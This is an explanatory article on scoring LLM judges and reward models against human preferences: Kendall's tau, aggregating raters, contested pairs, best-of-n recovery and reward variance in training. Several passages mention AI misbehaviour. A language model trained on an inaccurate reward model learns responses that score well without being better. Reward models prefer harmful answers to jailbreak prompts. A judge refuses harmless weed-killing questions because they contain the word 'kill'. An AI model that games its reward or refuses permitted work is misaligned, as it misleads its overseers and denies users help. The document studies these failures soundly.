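Researchers gave 16 language models transcripts of mathematics lessons for nine- to eleven-year-olds in four American school districts. The models rated aspects of the teaching such as behaviour management and how well the teacher dealt with pupils' errors. Experts had rated the same lessons from video. The researchers measured learning with "value-added" scores, which estimate how much more a teacher's pupils gained over a year than their earlier results and circumstances would predict. They then computed Kendall's tau between the models' ratings and the experts' ratings, and between the models' ratings and the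 value-added scores.

Models that agreed more with the experts did not agree more with the learning gains, and many had a negative tau with those gains. For how teachers dealt with pupils' errors, the median tau between a model's ratings and learning was about −0.15. When Hardy and Kim combined models, giving more weight to those that did well on a test of teaching knowledge, the median fell to −0.28. When they instead kept only lessons that three models rated identically, tau for behaviour management fell below −0.2.

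A tau of −0.28 corresponds to about 36% of pairs in the right order. The actual share was closer to half, because the researchers divided each tau by the square root of the tau between two measures of learning. This correction for noise in those measures moves tau further from zero but can't change its sign.

The checks described above make some of these results more convincing than others. The researchers had dealt with the reversed item, and the drop to −0.28 was statistically significant (p < 0.01). But the negative values for different models are far from independent evidence, because the models agreed with each other more than with the experts. The results for unanimous ratings come from a selected set of lessons, so they aren't directly comparable with the results for all lessons.

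The main reason for caution is that the experts' ratings barely predicted learning either. Their tau with learning was 0.12 for precise language, 0.07 for behaviour management, and 0.02 for both classroom dialogue and dealing with errors. A short segment of one lesson contains little information about a year's learning, whoever rates it. The study is therefore decent evidence that a model can agree with experts without agreeing with learning outcomes, but weaker evidence that the models give higher ratings to teaching that holds pupils back. Teachers might also correct more errors in a lesson because the class was struggling for some other reason, although Hardy and Kim's conclusions held when they adjusted for a range of background factors in a further analysis.

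The researchers suspect that the models respond to fluency, participation and other features that look like good teaching in a transcript. If so, replacing the model is unlikely to help much. They attribute only 15% of the variation in error to the choice of model and prompt.

### Faults and deliberate rules

Whether a negative tau is a fault depends on what the model was supposed to do. Suppose a user asks for instructions that a company's policy forbids, and there are two helpful responses and two refusals. Raters rank both helpful responses above both refusals. A model that follows the policy ranks both refusals higher, but agrees with the raters about which helpful response is clearer and which refusal is more polite. It matches the raters on two of the six pairs and reverses the other four, so its tau is −0.33 overall but +1 within each kind of response.

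Separating the refusals from the other responses shows that the disagreement is entirely about whether to refuse. If the company wants its model to refuse, the judge is working properly, and reversing its ranking would reward the responses that give forbidden instructions most clearly. But the ranking is wrong if the company uses the judge to predict user satisfaction.

A tester who suspects that a rule is responsible can ask a second group of raters to rank the responses by how well they follow the written rule, whatever they think of it. The two taus together are easier to interpret than either alone:

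| Tau with people applying the rule | Tau with people's own preferences | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | The model follows a rule that raters dislike |
| Negative | Negative | The model misapplies the rule, or follows some other standard |
| Negative | Positive | The model follows people's preferences at the expense of the rule |

The last row resembles the case in Wen and colleagues' benchmark where most judges favored the user over the system prompt. The reference followed the system prompt, so the negative correlations counted as a fault under the benchmark, even though many users might have agreed with the judges.

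A judge can also produce negative values by misapplying a refusal policy. For example, it may prefer responses that refuse to explain how to kill weeds because the question contains the word "kill". Raters applying the written rule would rank those refusals last, which puts the judge in the second row of the table. Testers should therefore compute tau separately for requests that the rule covers and requests that only resemble them.

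If raters dislike the result even when a model applies a rule correctly, that is a reason to review the rule, as OpenAI did with its Model Spec. Raters may have overlooked a danger that the rule exists to prevent, or the rule may forbid too much. Tau can't distinguish between these cases, but the raters' written explanations might.

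## What averaging across annotators hides

Model M's tau with the reference ranking is 0.67, but its taus with the five raters behind that ranking vary enormously:

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Mean | Reference ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | −1 | −1 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Model N | −1 | −1 | −0.67 | 1 | 1 | −0.13 | −0.67 |

Only rater 3 ranks the responses in the reference order, A C B D. Raters 4 and 5 each have a tau of −0.67 with the reference, even though it includes their votes. A tester who scored people the same way as models would conclude that two of the five raters disagree with human preferences.

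The tester could have found the split by computing tau between each pair of raters before merging their rankings. Tau averages 0.78 among raters 1, 2 and 3, is 1 between raters 4 and 5, and averages −0.89 between the two groups. Random errors can't explain this pattern if it recurs over many prompts, because they push the tau between two raters towards 0, not −1.

### Scale use and strength of feeling

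An average can also go against the majority. Suppose three raters score two responses from 1 to 10:

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 10 | 5 | 5 | 6.67 |
| Response B | 1 | 6 | 6 | 4.33 |

Response A's mean score is more than two points higher than B's, although two of the three raters prefer B. Rater 1 scores A nine points above B, which outweighs the other two raters' one-point preferences for B. A model that correctly predicted which response most raters prefer would have a tau of −1 against the ranking by mean score.

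A common remedy is to standardise the scores, subtracting each rater's mean and dividing by their standard deviation. With only two responses, every rater then gives one response +1 and the other −1, so B wins. But this assumes that rater 1 differs from the others in how they use the scale, and not in how strongly they prefer one response. If B recommends a food that rater 1 is allergic to, the nine-point gap is real and the tester shouldn't erase it. Rater 1's scores on other prompts can help distinguish the two cases. A rater who gives 1s and 10s everywhere is probably using the scale differently, while one who normally stays between 4 and 7 probably has a strong preference here.

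*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical case where ignoring how strongly people feel does harm. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This helps the majority slightly but deprives poorer students of information they need to afford college.

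As an invented example, suppose that mentioning the grant makes a response one point less useful to 80% of users and ten points more useful to the other 20%. The average user gains 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but the response that mentions the grant loses the vote by 80 to 20. A reference ranking based on votes would penalise a model for preferring the response that does more good overall. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't conclude that strong preferences should always prevail, though, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

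### Aggregation rules that disagree

The five aggregation rules give the same order in the running example, but they don't always. Suppose three raters rank four responses A B C D and two rank them B C D A:

| Response | Places | Mean position |
|---|---|---|
| B | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1.6 |
| A | 1, 1, 1, 4, 4 | 2.2 |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2.6 |
| D | 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 | 3.6 |

The responses rank B A C D by mean position but A B C D by pairwise majority, where A beats each of the others by 3 votes to 2. A model that ranks them A B C D has a tau of 0.67 with the mean-position order and 1 with the majority order, a difference that comes only from how the raters' rankings are combined.

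Pairwise majority and mean position are both valid rules, but only mean position takes into account how far apart a rater places two responses. A is most raters' favourite, but 40% put it last, while nobody puts B below second.

Mean position also depends on which other responses are in the test. If the raters had seen only A and B, A would have come first, with a mean position of 1.4 against B's 1.6. Adding C, which nobody ranks first, moves A's mean position to 1.8 and leaves B's at 1.6. This puts B ahead of A in the reference order, even though no rater has changed their mind about either.

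The same thing happens when a laboratory trains a reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training on pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, which they define as a response's average probability of being preferred to the others. Against the other three responses, B's average probability is (0.4 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.80 and A's is 0.60. A reward model trained on these five raters would therefore rank B above A, although 60% of them prefer A. If a tester scored it against the majority order, it would get that pair wrong for having learned exactly what its training rewarded. (The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn with equal probability and a model flexible enough to learn any set of scores, so real reward models will follow the rule only roughly.)

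Even when the majority and the average rating agree, the Borda count can differ from both. Suppose three raters score A, B, C and D at 10, 5, 4 and 3, and two others score them at 3, 6, 5 and 4. The mean ratings are 7.2, 5.4, 4.4 and 3.4, so the average and the majority both give the order A, B, C, D, but the Borda count puts B first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the average ratings from choices between pairs, because the choices don't record how strongly people feel.

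Raters can manipulate mean position by misreporting their preferences. If two of the three raters who prefer A B C D claimed to prefer A D C B, the mean positions would be 2.2 for A, 2.4 for B, 2.6 for C and 2.8 for D, making their true order the reference. Paid raters seldom have a reason to misreport or know how others will answer, but volunteers who want to promote a viewpoint might do so.

An easy precaution is to form the reference ranking by two different rules and report the model's tau with each. If the two values differ much, the tester should find out which responses caused the difference, since they are likely to be ones that some people love and others hate.

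### Majorities that run in a circle

Sometimes the majority preferences don't form a consistent order. Suppose three raters rank responses A, B and C from best to worst as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Averaging the positions doesn't separate the responses either, because each has a mean position of 2.

Sorting software often leaves tied responses in the order of the file. The reference would then be A B C only because the file lists them that way, and a model that ranked the responses in that order would get a perfect score, even though its taus with the three raters are 1, −0.33 and −0.33, an average of 0.11. The tester should instead record a three-way tie and leave the prompt out for every model.

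No ranking can match more than two of the three majority votes here. An LLM judge that compares each pair separately could match all three, but only if its preferences were circular. Circular preferences normally suggest an unreliable judge, but in this case they would correctly reflect the group's majority preferences.

Such circles are probably uncommon. If three raters each ranked three responses at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 5.6%, would produce one. People's preferences usually agree more than random rankings do, which makes circles rarer, but a test with thousands of prompts could still contain some.

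### Who is on the panel

An average across annotators gives more influence to a group that supplies more raters. Suppose a tester wants to represent two equally large groups, X and Y, but recruits 80 people from X and 20 from Y. In X, 70% prefer response A to response B, and in Y, 10% do. Of the 100 raters, 56 + 2 = 58 prefer A, so the reference ranking puts A first. If the two groups are weighted equally, 40% prefer A, and the reference ranking puts B first.

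The tester can correct this by counting each rater from Y as 2.5 people and each rater from X as 0.625. The result then depends heavily on the 20 raters from Y, and the weighted panel is only about as precise as 64 equally weighted raters. The tester also has to decide which population to represent. A company might weight raters to match its present users, its future users or the general public, and the reference ranking could be different in each case.

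### How much raters disagree, and why

Many published datasets contain only the merged label for each pair, so nobody can check for these problems. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) released the individual judgements behind two datasets. MultiPref has four raters for each of about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of about 12,000. The original release of HelpSteer2 had left out the samples with high disagreement. The researchers counted a pair as contested if raters favoured different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference, which was true of 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

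These figures don't prove that people are deeply divided, because even if 90% of people preferred the same response in every pair, four randomly chosen raters would still disagree on 34% of pairs. A stricter count is more informative. On 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, each response had at least one rater who strongly preferred it.

To find out why raters disagreed, three of the researchers examined 50 contested pairs from each dataset and noted the likely causes, sometimes several for one pair. The most common were:

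| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several reasonable interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from differences in taste and that laboratories are wrong to treat it as noise. The samples are small, and the researchers' own labels agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Still, errors appeared in at most a quarter of the contested pairs, so carelessness is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

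Disagreement about length is particularly relevant to testers. Raters as a group tend to favour longer responses, and averaging hides the many individuals who don't. A model that follows the average will consistently give them longer responses than they want.

### How models do on contested pairs

A model that captured human disagreement would give two responses similar scores when people disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues found little sign of this. They trained a reward model to predict HelpSteer2's merged helpfulness ratings, which run from 1 to 5. The average gap between its scores for two responses was 1.57 points where raters agreed on a winner and 1.22 where they disagreed. On the most strongly contested pairs, where the gap should have been smallest, it was 1.34. An LLM judge named a winner on 73.1% of the MultiPref pairs where raters agreed and 73.8% of those where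 they disagreed. It named a winner on only 42.6% of the pairs that most raters had called equal, so it could detect some ties.

Pairwise accuracy doesn't reveal this weakness. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary reward models with one that predicts both an average score for each response and how much people's scores will vary. All three in this table started from the same small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

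| Reward model, tested on MultiPref | Pairwise accuracy | Ability to spot contested pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained on merged labels | 0.663 | 0.458 |
| Ordinary, trained on every rater's label | 0.648 | 0.438 |
| Predicts an average and a spread | 0.664 | 0.615 |

The last column is the probability that the model rates a random contested pair as more contested than a random agreed pair, so guessing would give 0.5. For the ordinary models, the researchers treated a small gap in score as a sign of disagreement. The first and third models have nearly the same accuracy, but only the third distinguishes contested pairs from agreed ones better than guessing would, and its 0.615 is still modest.

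The second row is surprising. When raters split 60 to 40 on a pair, the two responses should get similar scores, so training on every rater's label should have taught the model to recognise contested pairs. It didn't, which suggests that keeping individual labels isn't enough if the model still gives each response a single score.

*Artificial Hivemind*, with its 25 raters per item, offers a closer look at disagreement. The researchers sorted responses by how widely their ratings were spread. Language models' probabilities, reward models' scores and LLM judges' ratings all correlated much less with the average human rating on the most disputed responses than on the full set. The correlations also fell among responses of similar average quality. According to the researchers, people may prefer different responses yet rate them about equally on average, while reward models score one well above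 another. (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues' critique of the paper, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), disputes its claims about how similar models' outputs are but doesn't re-examine this finding.)

Part of the drop would occur even with a perfect model. If 25 ratings of a response have a standard deviation of 1.5, their average has a standard error of 0.3. If the true averages of the responses also vary by only about 0.3, a model that predicted them exactly would have a correlation of 0.71 with the observed averages. With a standard deviation of 0.5 among the ratings, the correlation would be 0.95. For the pairwise data, the researchers chose pairs where the vote was close to even, which leaves little difference for any model to predict. The results are evidence that a model's overall correlation overstates how well it does on disputed responses, but they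 don't show how much of the shortfall comes from the model's errors.

### When the choice of reference changes the result

Where people disagree, the choice of human reference can change which model looks best. In one dataset that Elangovan and colleagues analysed, three experts rated the relevance of each summary. Of the three judge models compared on the summaries with the most disagreement, Mistral Large had the highest Spearman correlation with the experts' median rating (0.42) and Claude 3 Sonnet had the lowest (0.36). Against a single expert's ratings, Sonnet had the highest correlation (0.22) and Mistral had 0.19. With about 300 summaries, these gaps are too small to show which judge is better, and a tester who reported only one of the references would not see the ranking change.

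The way testers combine a model's repeated ratings also affects its measured agreement with people. Elangovan and colleagues collected 20 ratings per summary from each judge. Among the summaries that all three experts rated the same, Sonnet's correlation with people was 0.49 using medians and 0.60 using means. The human median and mean are identical for these summaries, so the whole difference came from how the researchers combined Sonnet's ratings. Medians produce more ties, which discard information about the order.

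A study of image generators shows how a consensus can hide differences in raters' tastes. In *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks*, Ge, Luo and colleagues (2025) had five members of their group rank the outputs of eight models for 200 prompts. They merged the rankings by Kemeny's rule and compared the result with the scores of three AI judges. Tau-b was 0.117 for GPT-4o, 0.083 for Gemini 2.0 and 0.045 for Qwen2.5-VL, and the Qwen2.5-VL value wasn't significantly different from zero. If ties were rare, GPT-4o agreed with the consensus on only about 56% of pairs.

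Ge and colleagues then compared the judges with each rater separately. Three raters, all graduate students on the project, agreed closely with one another. The other two, both undergraduates, had notably different preferences, some of which matched the judges better. If three of five raters hold the same order, Kemeny's rule returns that order, whatever the other two prefer. These three didn't agree perfectly, but they probably had most of the influence over the consensus.

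This doesn't mean the judges did well, because their correlations with individual raters were also weak. The researchers broke ties in the judges' scores at random, which also pulls tau towards zero. But the five separate results are more useful than the consensus for finding out whose taste the judges came closest to. With only five raters, all from one research group, we can't tell which of the two tastes is more common among users.

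### Reporting agreement for each rater

The simplest remedy is to compute a model's mean tau with each rater and publish the distribution. For model M, the mean over raters is 0.13, the median is 0.67, and 40% of raters have a negative tau. These figures show that the model suits some people very well and others very badly.

This requires several prompts from each rater, because a tau from one prompt is mostly noise. In OpenAI's study of its Model Spec, each rater judged between 5 and 20 prompts. If a model's tau with a given person varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.5, that person's mean tau has a standard error of 0.22 after 5 prompts and 0.11 after 20. The raters' means would differ by about that much even if the model suited everyone equally well.

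A tester can subtract the noise from the spread in raters' means. If each rater ranks ten prompts, the noise in each rater's mean has a standard deviation of 0.5 / √10 = 0.16. If the raters' means have a standard deviation of 0.30, the real differences between people have a standard deviation of about √(0.30² − 0.16²) = 0.25. A result close to zero would mean that the average describes nearly everyone.

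Judging a model by its lowest tau with any rater prevents it from doing well by ignoring a minority, but can reward a ranking that suits almost nobody. A model that ranked the responses A D C B would have a tau of 0 with raters 1, 2, 4 and 5, and 0.33 with rater 3. Its lowest tau, 0, is far better than model M's −1, but the model agrees with four of the five raters no more than guessing would.

### Scores for groups

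Reporting scores by country, age or expertise is more practical when each rater has ranked only a few prompts. The main drawback is lower precision. If raters' mean taus have a standard deviation of 0.30, the average for a group of 20 people has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.13. Two such groups could easily differ by 0.15 by chance. A tester who compares many groups will find some large differences by chance, so it is best to choose the groups before looking at the results.

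Grouping raters by age, country or profession may also miss the real divisions in their preferences. Raters 4 and 5 might have none of these in common but both like detailed answers. A tester can instead group raters by how they rank responses, but must then score the model on different prompts from those used to form the groups. Otherwise, chance similarities between raters will make the groups look more distinct than they are.

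Anonymous choices between pairs can't distinguish two equal groups with opposite rankings from a population with no preferences. Suppose that half of a population ranks three responses A B C and the other half ranks them C B A. Every pair splits 50 to 50, just as it would if everyone answered at random. Asking people to choose the best of the three reveals the difference, because people in the divided population never choose B, while people answering at random choose it a third of the time.

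In *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025), Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues prove a general version of this for a standard model of choice, in which the values people place on the responses follow a joint normal distribution. They show that best-of-three choices can reveal whether people who like one response also tend to like another, which pairwise choices can't. Laboratories that collect only anonymous pairwise choices would have to change their methods to learn this. Storing rater identifiers helps, because it links one person's choices across pairs. A tester who has full rankings already has this information, because each ranking of four responses shows the person's favourite in every set of three.

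### Predicting how people divide

A model can also try to predict what share of people will prefer each response. To score such predictions, the tester can take the squared difference between the predicted probability and each rater's actual choice, recorded as 1 or 0, and average these differences. Lower is better. If 60% of people prefer A, the expected scores are:

| Predicted probability that a rater prefers A | Expected score |
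|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.24 |
| 95% | 0.36 |

The correct prediction scores best, and an overconfident one scores much worse. The tester doesn't need many raters for each pair, because the score can be computed from single choices. But a correct prediction beats a prediction of 50% by only 0.01, so it takes many judgements to detect the difference.

Elangovan and colleagues propose a different measure for when the model also answers each item several times. They group items by median human rating or majority choice, then compare the spread of people's answers in each group with the spread of the model's. They charted these spreads and found a fault that a correlation hides. When Mistral Large rated summaries for coherence from 1 to 5, it never gave a 1 and almost never a 5, although people's median rating was 5 for over 24% of the summaries.

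Grouping pairs can also hide disagreement between a judge and people, as the researchers acknowledge. Suppose people unanimously prefer the first response in five pairs and prefer it by 60% to 40% in another five, so that 80% of all their choices go to the first response. A judge that chose the first response 60% of the time on the unanimous pairs and every time on the divided ones would also reach 80%. The overall distributions would match exactly, even though the judge's rates for the two sets of pairs were swapped.

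The same problem affects win rates, the share of comparisons that one model wins. In a set of just 38 comparisons between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that Elangovan and colleagues examined, people preferred GPT-4's response 53% of the time. Claude 3 Sonnet, as judge, preferred it 45% of the time, and GPT-4, as judge, preferred its own response 74% of the time. Sonnet's figure was closer to the human one, but Sonnet agreed with the human majority on only 50% of the individual comparisons, while GPT-4 agreed on 61%.

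Predicting a spread of scores is useful only if the spread is then used to judge responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on data where some raters had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The reward models weren't told which question each rater had answered. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response to the safe one on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A reward model that predicted a spread did so on 32.1%. The rate fell to 13.4% when the researchers judged each response by the bottom 1% of its predicted spread, which penalized responses that one set of raters would hate. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, slightly below the ordinary model's 68.2%.

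### Separating contested pairs

Another option is to remove prompts that divide people. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model that predicts the spread of ratings to find such prompts in WildBench, a benchmark where an LLM judge scores responses to real users' requests. They read the 50 prompts with the highest predicted disagreement. In 21 of these, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred compliance every time. Eight of the 50 were unclear requests. In six of those, a model asked for clarification, and it lost in five of the six.

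The researchers argue that a benchmark of general ability shouldn't penalise a model for following a consistent policy on questions that divide people, and they recommend removing these prompts. But the benchmark then contains no evidence about how models handle them. A company that wants to know whether its model's refusals annoy users needs these prompts, and would do better to keep them and report a separate score for them.

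The tester also has to identify the contested pairs correctly, which is difficult with few raters. Some truly divisive pairs will end up in the "agreed" set by chance, and the opposite error is also common, as the 34% figure above shows. The ceiling is much lower on contested pairs, so even the best possible model will score lower on them.

### The case for averaging

If raters share underlying preferences and differ only because they make mistakes, their average is better than any individual rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a related result for reward models: standard training recovers the order of the average ratings if people's ratings scatter around the average in the same way for every response, and if a person's deviation on one response is unrelated to their deviation on another. The running example doesn't meet the second condition, because the raters who dislike A are the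 same ones who like D.

Averaging is also hard to avoid when a company needs one default for everyone. Raters 4 and 5 rank the responses in the opposite order to raters 1 and 2, so any single ranking that raises tau with one group lowers it by the same amount with the other. No single ranking matches more of the individual preferences than the reference ranking does. Model M disagrees with raters 4 and 5 on every pair (a tau of −1), which is a real disadvantage for them, but replacing M with model N would only shift that disadvantage to a larger group.

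The company has better options if it doesn't need a single default. For example, if D is detailed and A is brief, the company could let users choose how much detail they want. It would only know to offer that choice if it had looked at the raters separately.

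## What agreement with human preferences predicts

Testers usually measure a model's agreement with human preferences because someone wants to use the model to choose the best of several responses, train a language model or rank a set of language models. Many readers also take agreement as a sign that the preferred answers are correct. A score that is good evidence for one of these purposes can be poor evidence for another.

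### Choosing the best of several responses

A company can have a language model write several responses to a prompt and show the user only the one that a judge or reward model scores highest. This is called best-of-n selection. A natural way to assess it is recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best responses − quality of random picks),

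where each quality is an average over prompts. In the example, we can measure quality by Borda points, which were 9 for A, 8 for C, 7 for B and 6 for D. A random pick averages 7.5. Model M picks A, so its recovery is 100%. The ranking C A B D has the same pairwise accuracy as M's but picks C, for a recovery of 0.5 / 1.5 = 33%. Model N picks D and has a recovery of −100%.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, the study in which GPT-5 tied 67% of pairs, measured recovery on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four responses to each. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over all the responses, which many teams would consider good enough. Its recovery was only 21.0%, and it picked the best response 31.6% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. (The reference scores came with an earlier dataset, and the paper doesn't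 show that they reflect human votes.)

The overall correlation of 0.47 was misleading because it pooled responses to different prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27 and the mean tau-b was 0.26. These figures imply that differences between responses to the same prompt contributed only about 0.06 of the 0.47.

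Ties made the problem worse because more than one response almost always shared the top score, so the final choice was partly random. The model's pairwise accuracy was 55.2%, with half credit for ties.

The study also shows that the overall correlation can rise without any benefit to users. Rescaling five judges' scores to match the reference scores more closely raised their correlations by about 23% on average, but recovery hardly changed because the rescaling didn't change the order of the responses. Adding a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt's four responses raised GPT-5's correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at choosing among the original four.

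On a smaller set of 500 prompts, judges with higher correlations within prompts mostly had higher recovery:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Asking GPT-5 to compare responses directly recovered much of the lost information, at least when it chose between only two. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Where GPT-5 had given two responses the same score but the reference scores differed, its direct choices were right 78.5% of the time, so it could often tell which response was better even though its scores were too coarse to show it.

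With four responses to choose from, the evidence on whether direct comparison works better than scoring is mixed. When the study combined the available pairwise choices for 3,741 prompts, recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of these prompts had all six comparisons. In a test with all six, direct comparison did worse than scoring. GPT-5's recovery was 68.6% with comparisons and 79.8% with scores, and GPT-4.1-mini's was 12.3% and 26.2%. That test had only 40 prompts for GPT-5 and 100 for GPT-4.1-mini, and GPT-5's 79.8% is so far above its 21.0% in the main test that the two are hardly comparable. Anyone who plans to use a judge for best-of-four selection should measure its recovery on that task, with responses from the language model whose outputs it will judge.

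### Training a language model on the scores

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to link reward models' test scores to the results of training. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored the responses. For each prompt, they paired the response each reward model scored highest with one it scored lower. They then trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs and put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, where volunteers cast 12,190 votes in six days.

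The choice of reward model made a modest difference. The best of the nine language models had an Arena score of 1216 and the worst had 1172, so people would prefer the best one's response over the worst one's about 56% of the time. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original model's 1178, though these differences could be due to chance.

Frick and colleagues then checked which measures would have predicted these results. Pairwise accuracy on 16,038 human preferences predicted them best, and the correlation between their benchmark and the Arena scores reached 0.77. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest category, such as mathematics or hard prompts, tended to predict the results better than its average accuracy did. The researchers suggest that a language model can exploit any weakness in the reward model during training. Scores on RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark at the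 time, correlated negatively with the results.

A correlation of 0.77 from only nine reward models has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.95. The researchers had also tried many measures, so chance probably inflated the correlation of the best one.

Kendall's tau between a reward model's ranking of 20 language models and people's ranking of them had almost no relationship with the outcome. This suggests that a reward model's ability to rank language models is a poor predictor of how well it will train one. The result isn't evidence against tau computed within prompts, which carries the same information as pairwise accuracy.

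Later work explains why reward models with equal accuracy can give different training results. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, training makes responses with above-average scores more likely. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the size of each adjustment depends on the gaps between them. In the simplest case, where training can adjust each response's probability separately, the push on a response is

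push = probability of the response × (its score − the average score).

Suppose a language model writes each of the example's four responses with a probability of 25%, and the reference ranking is A C B D. One reward model has perfect accuracy but small gaps between its scores, and another puts B above C but has large gaps:

| Reward model | A | C | B | D | Pairwise accuracy | Push on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
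| Small gaps | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.004 |
| Large gaps | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.150 |

The second reward model pushes the language model towards A 40 times as hard. Its mistake about B and C matters little by comparison, because the main effect is still to make the best response more likely.

If a reward model compresses all its scores equally, a laboratory can simply multiply them. The harder case is a reward model that clearly separates good responses from nonsense but barely separates the responses that the language model actually writes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this separation by the reward variance, the variance of the scores over responses that the language model is likely to produce. They prove that the minimum time needed to improve the language model by a given amount grows as the variance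 shrinks, in proportion to

1 / ∛variance.

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. In the simple case above, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can provably be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast if it scores one good response far above all the others.

To test the theory, they trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, with several reward models. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for people and supplied the correct preferences. The researchers adjusted the reward models to a common scale, so the differences in variance in this table aren't just differences in units:

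| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on an existing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's responses | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Trained only on the existing dataset | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Perfect order, compressed gaps | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The researchers made the third reward model, an artificial one, by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. Despite its perfect accuracy, it improved Pythia significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Across six reward models, improvement after one pass through the prompts correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy correlated with improvement more strongly than either did alone, at 0.94. The negative correlation is partly due to including the artificial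 model, and Razin and colleagues don't claim that accuracy is harmful.

Accuracy matters more as training continues. With an inaccurate reward model, the language model eventually learns to produce responses that score well without being better, and their true quality levels off or falls. One publicly available reward model gave scores with the highest variance for every language model tested, and its scores rose the most during training, but training with it did not produce the best responses because it was too inaccurate.

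The reward model in the second row of the table would score higher than the one in the first row on a benchmark of existing responses, with an accuracy of 0.762 against 0.630, but it is less accurate on the responses it would have to score in training. Reward models with this pattern trained Pythia poorly. The best reward model also varied from one language model to another, so no single benchmark ranking can be right for all of them. A tester who wants to predict training results should therefore measure both accuracy and variance on responses from the language model the laboratory intends to train.

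These results are consistent with the 2024 experiment, where accuracy was the best predictor. Each reward model in that experiment only selected pairs of responses, and the training method never used the sizes of the reward model's scores, so small gaps between scores couldn't slow training. Best-of-n selection also ignores the sizes of the gaps, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

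*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) goes further, arguing that different errors affect training in different ways, while accuracy treats every disagreement with the true preferences as harmful. The formula for the push shows one reason why errors differ. If a reward model reverses two responses that the language model almost never writes, the mistake has almost no effect at first because both probabilities are close to zero. The same mistake about two common responses could lead training in the wrong direction.

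### Ranking whole language models

A judge with modest accuracy on single responses can still rank language models well, because many of its errors cancel out over a large number of prompts. Suppose that people prefer model X's response to model Y's on 60% of prompts, and that a judge agrees with people 65% of the time, whichever model they prefer. The judge then prefers X on

0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 53%

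of prompts. On a single prompt, that is barely better than a coin toss. Over 100 prompts, the judge puts X ahead about 73% of the time, and over 1,000 prompts about 97% of the time.

The errors cancel only if they favour neither model. Suppose instead that Y writes in a style the judge favours, so that the judge agrees with people on 55% of the prompts where they prefer X and 80% of those where they prefer Y. Its overall accuracy is still 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 65%. But it now prefers X on only 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 41% of prompts, so using more prompts makes it more likely to rank the wrong model first.

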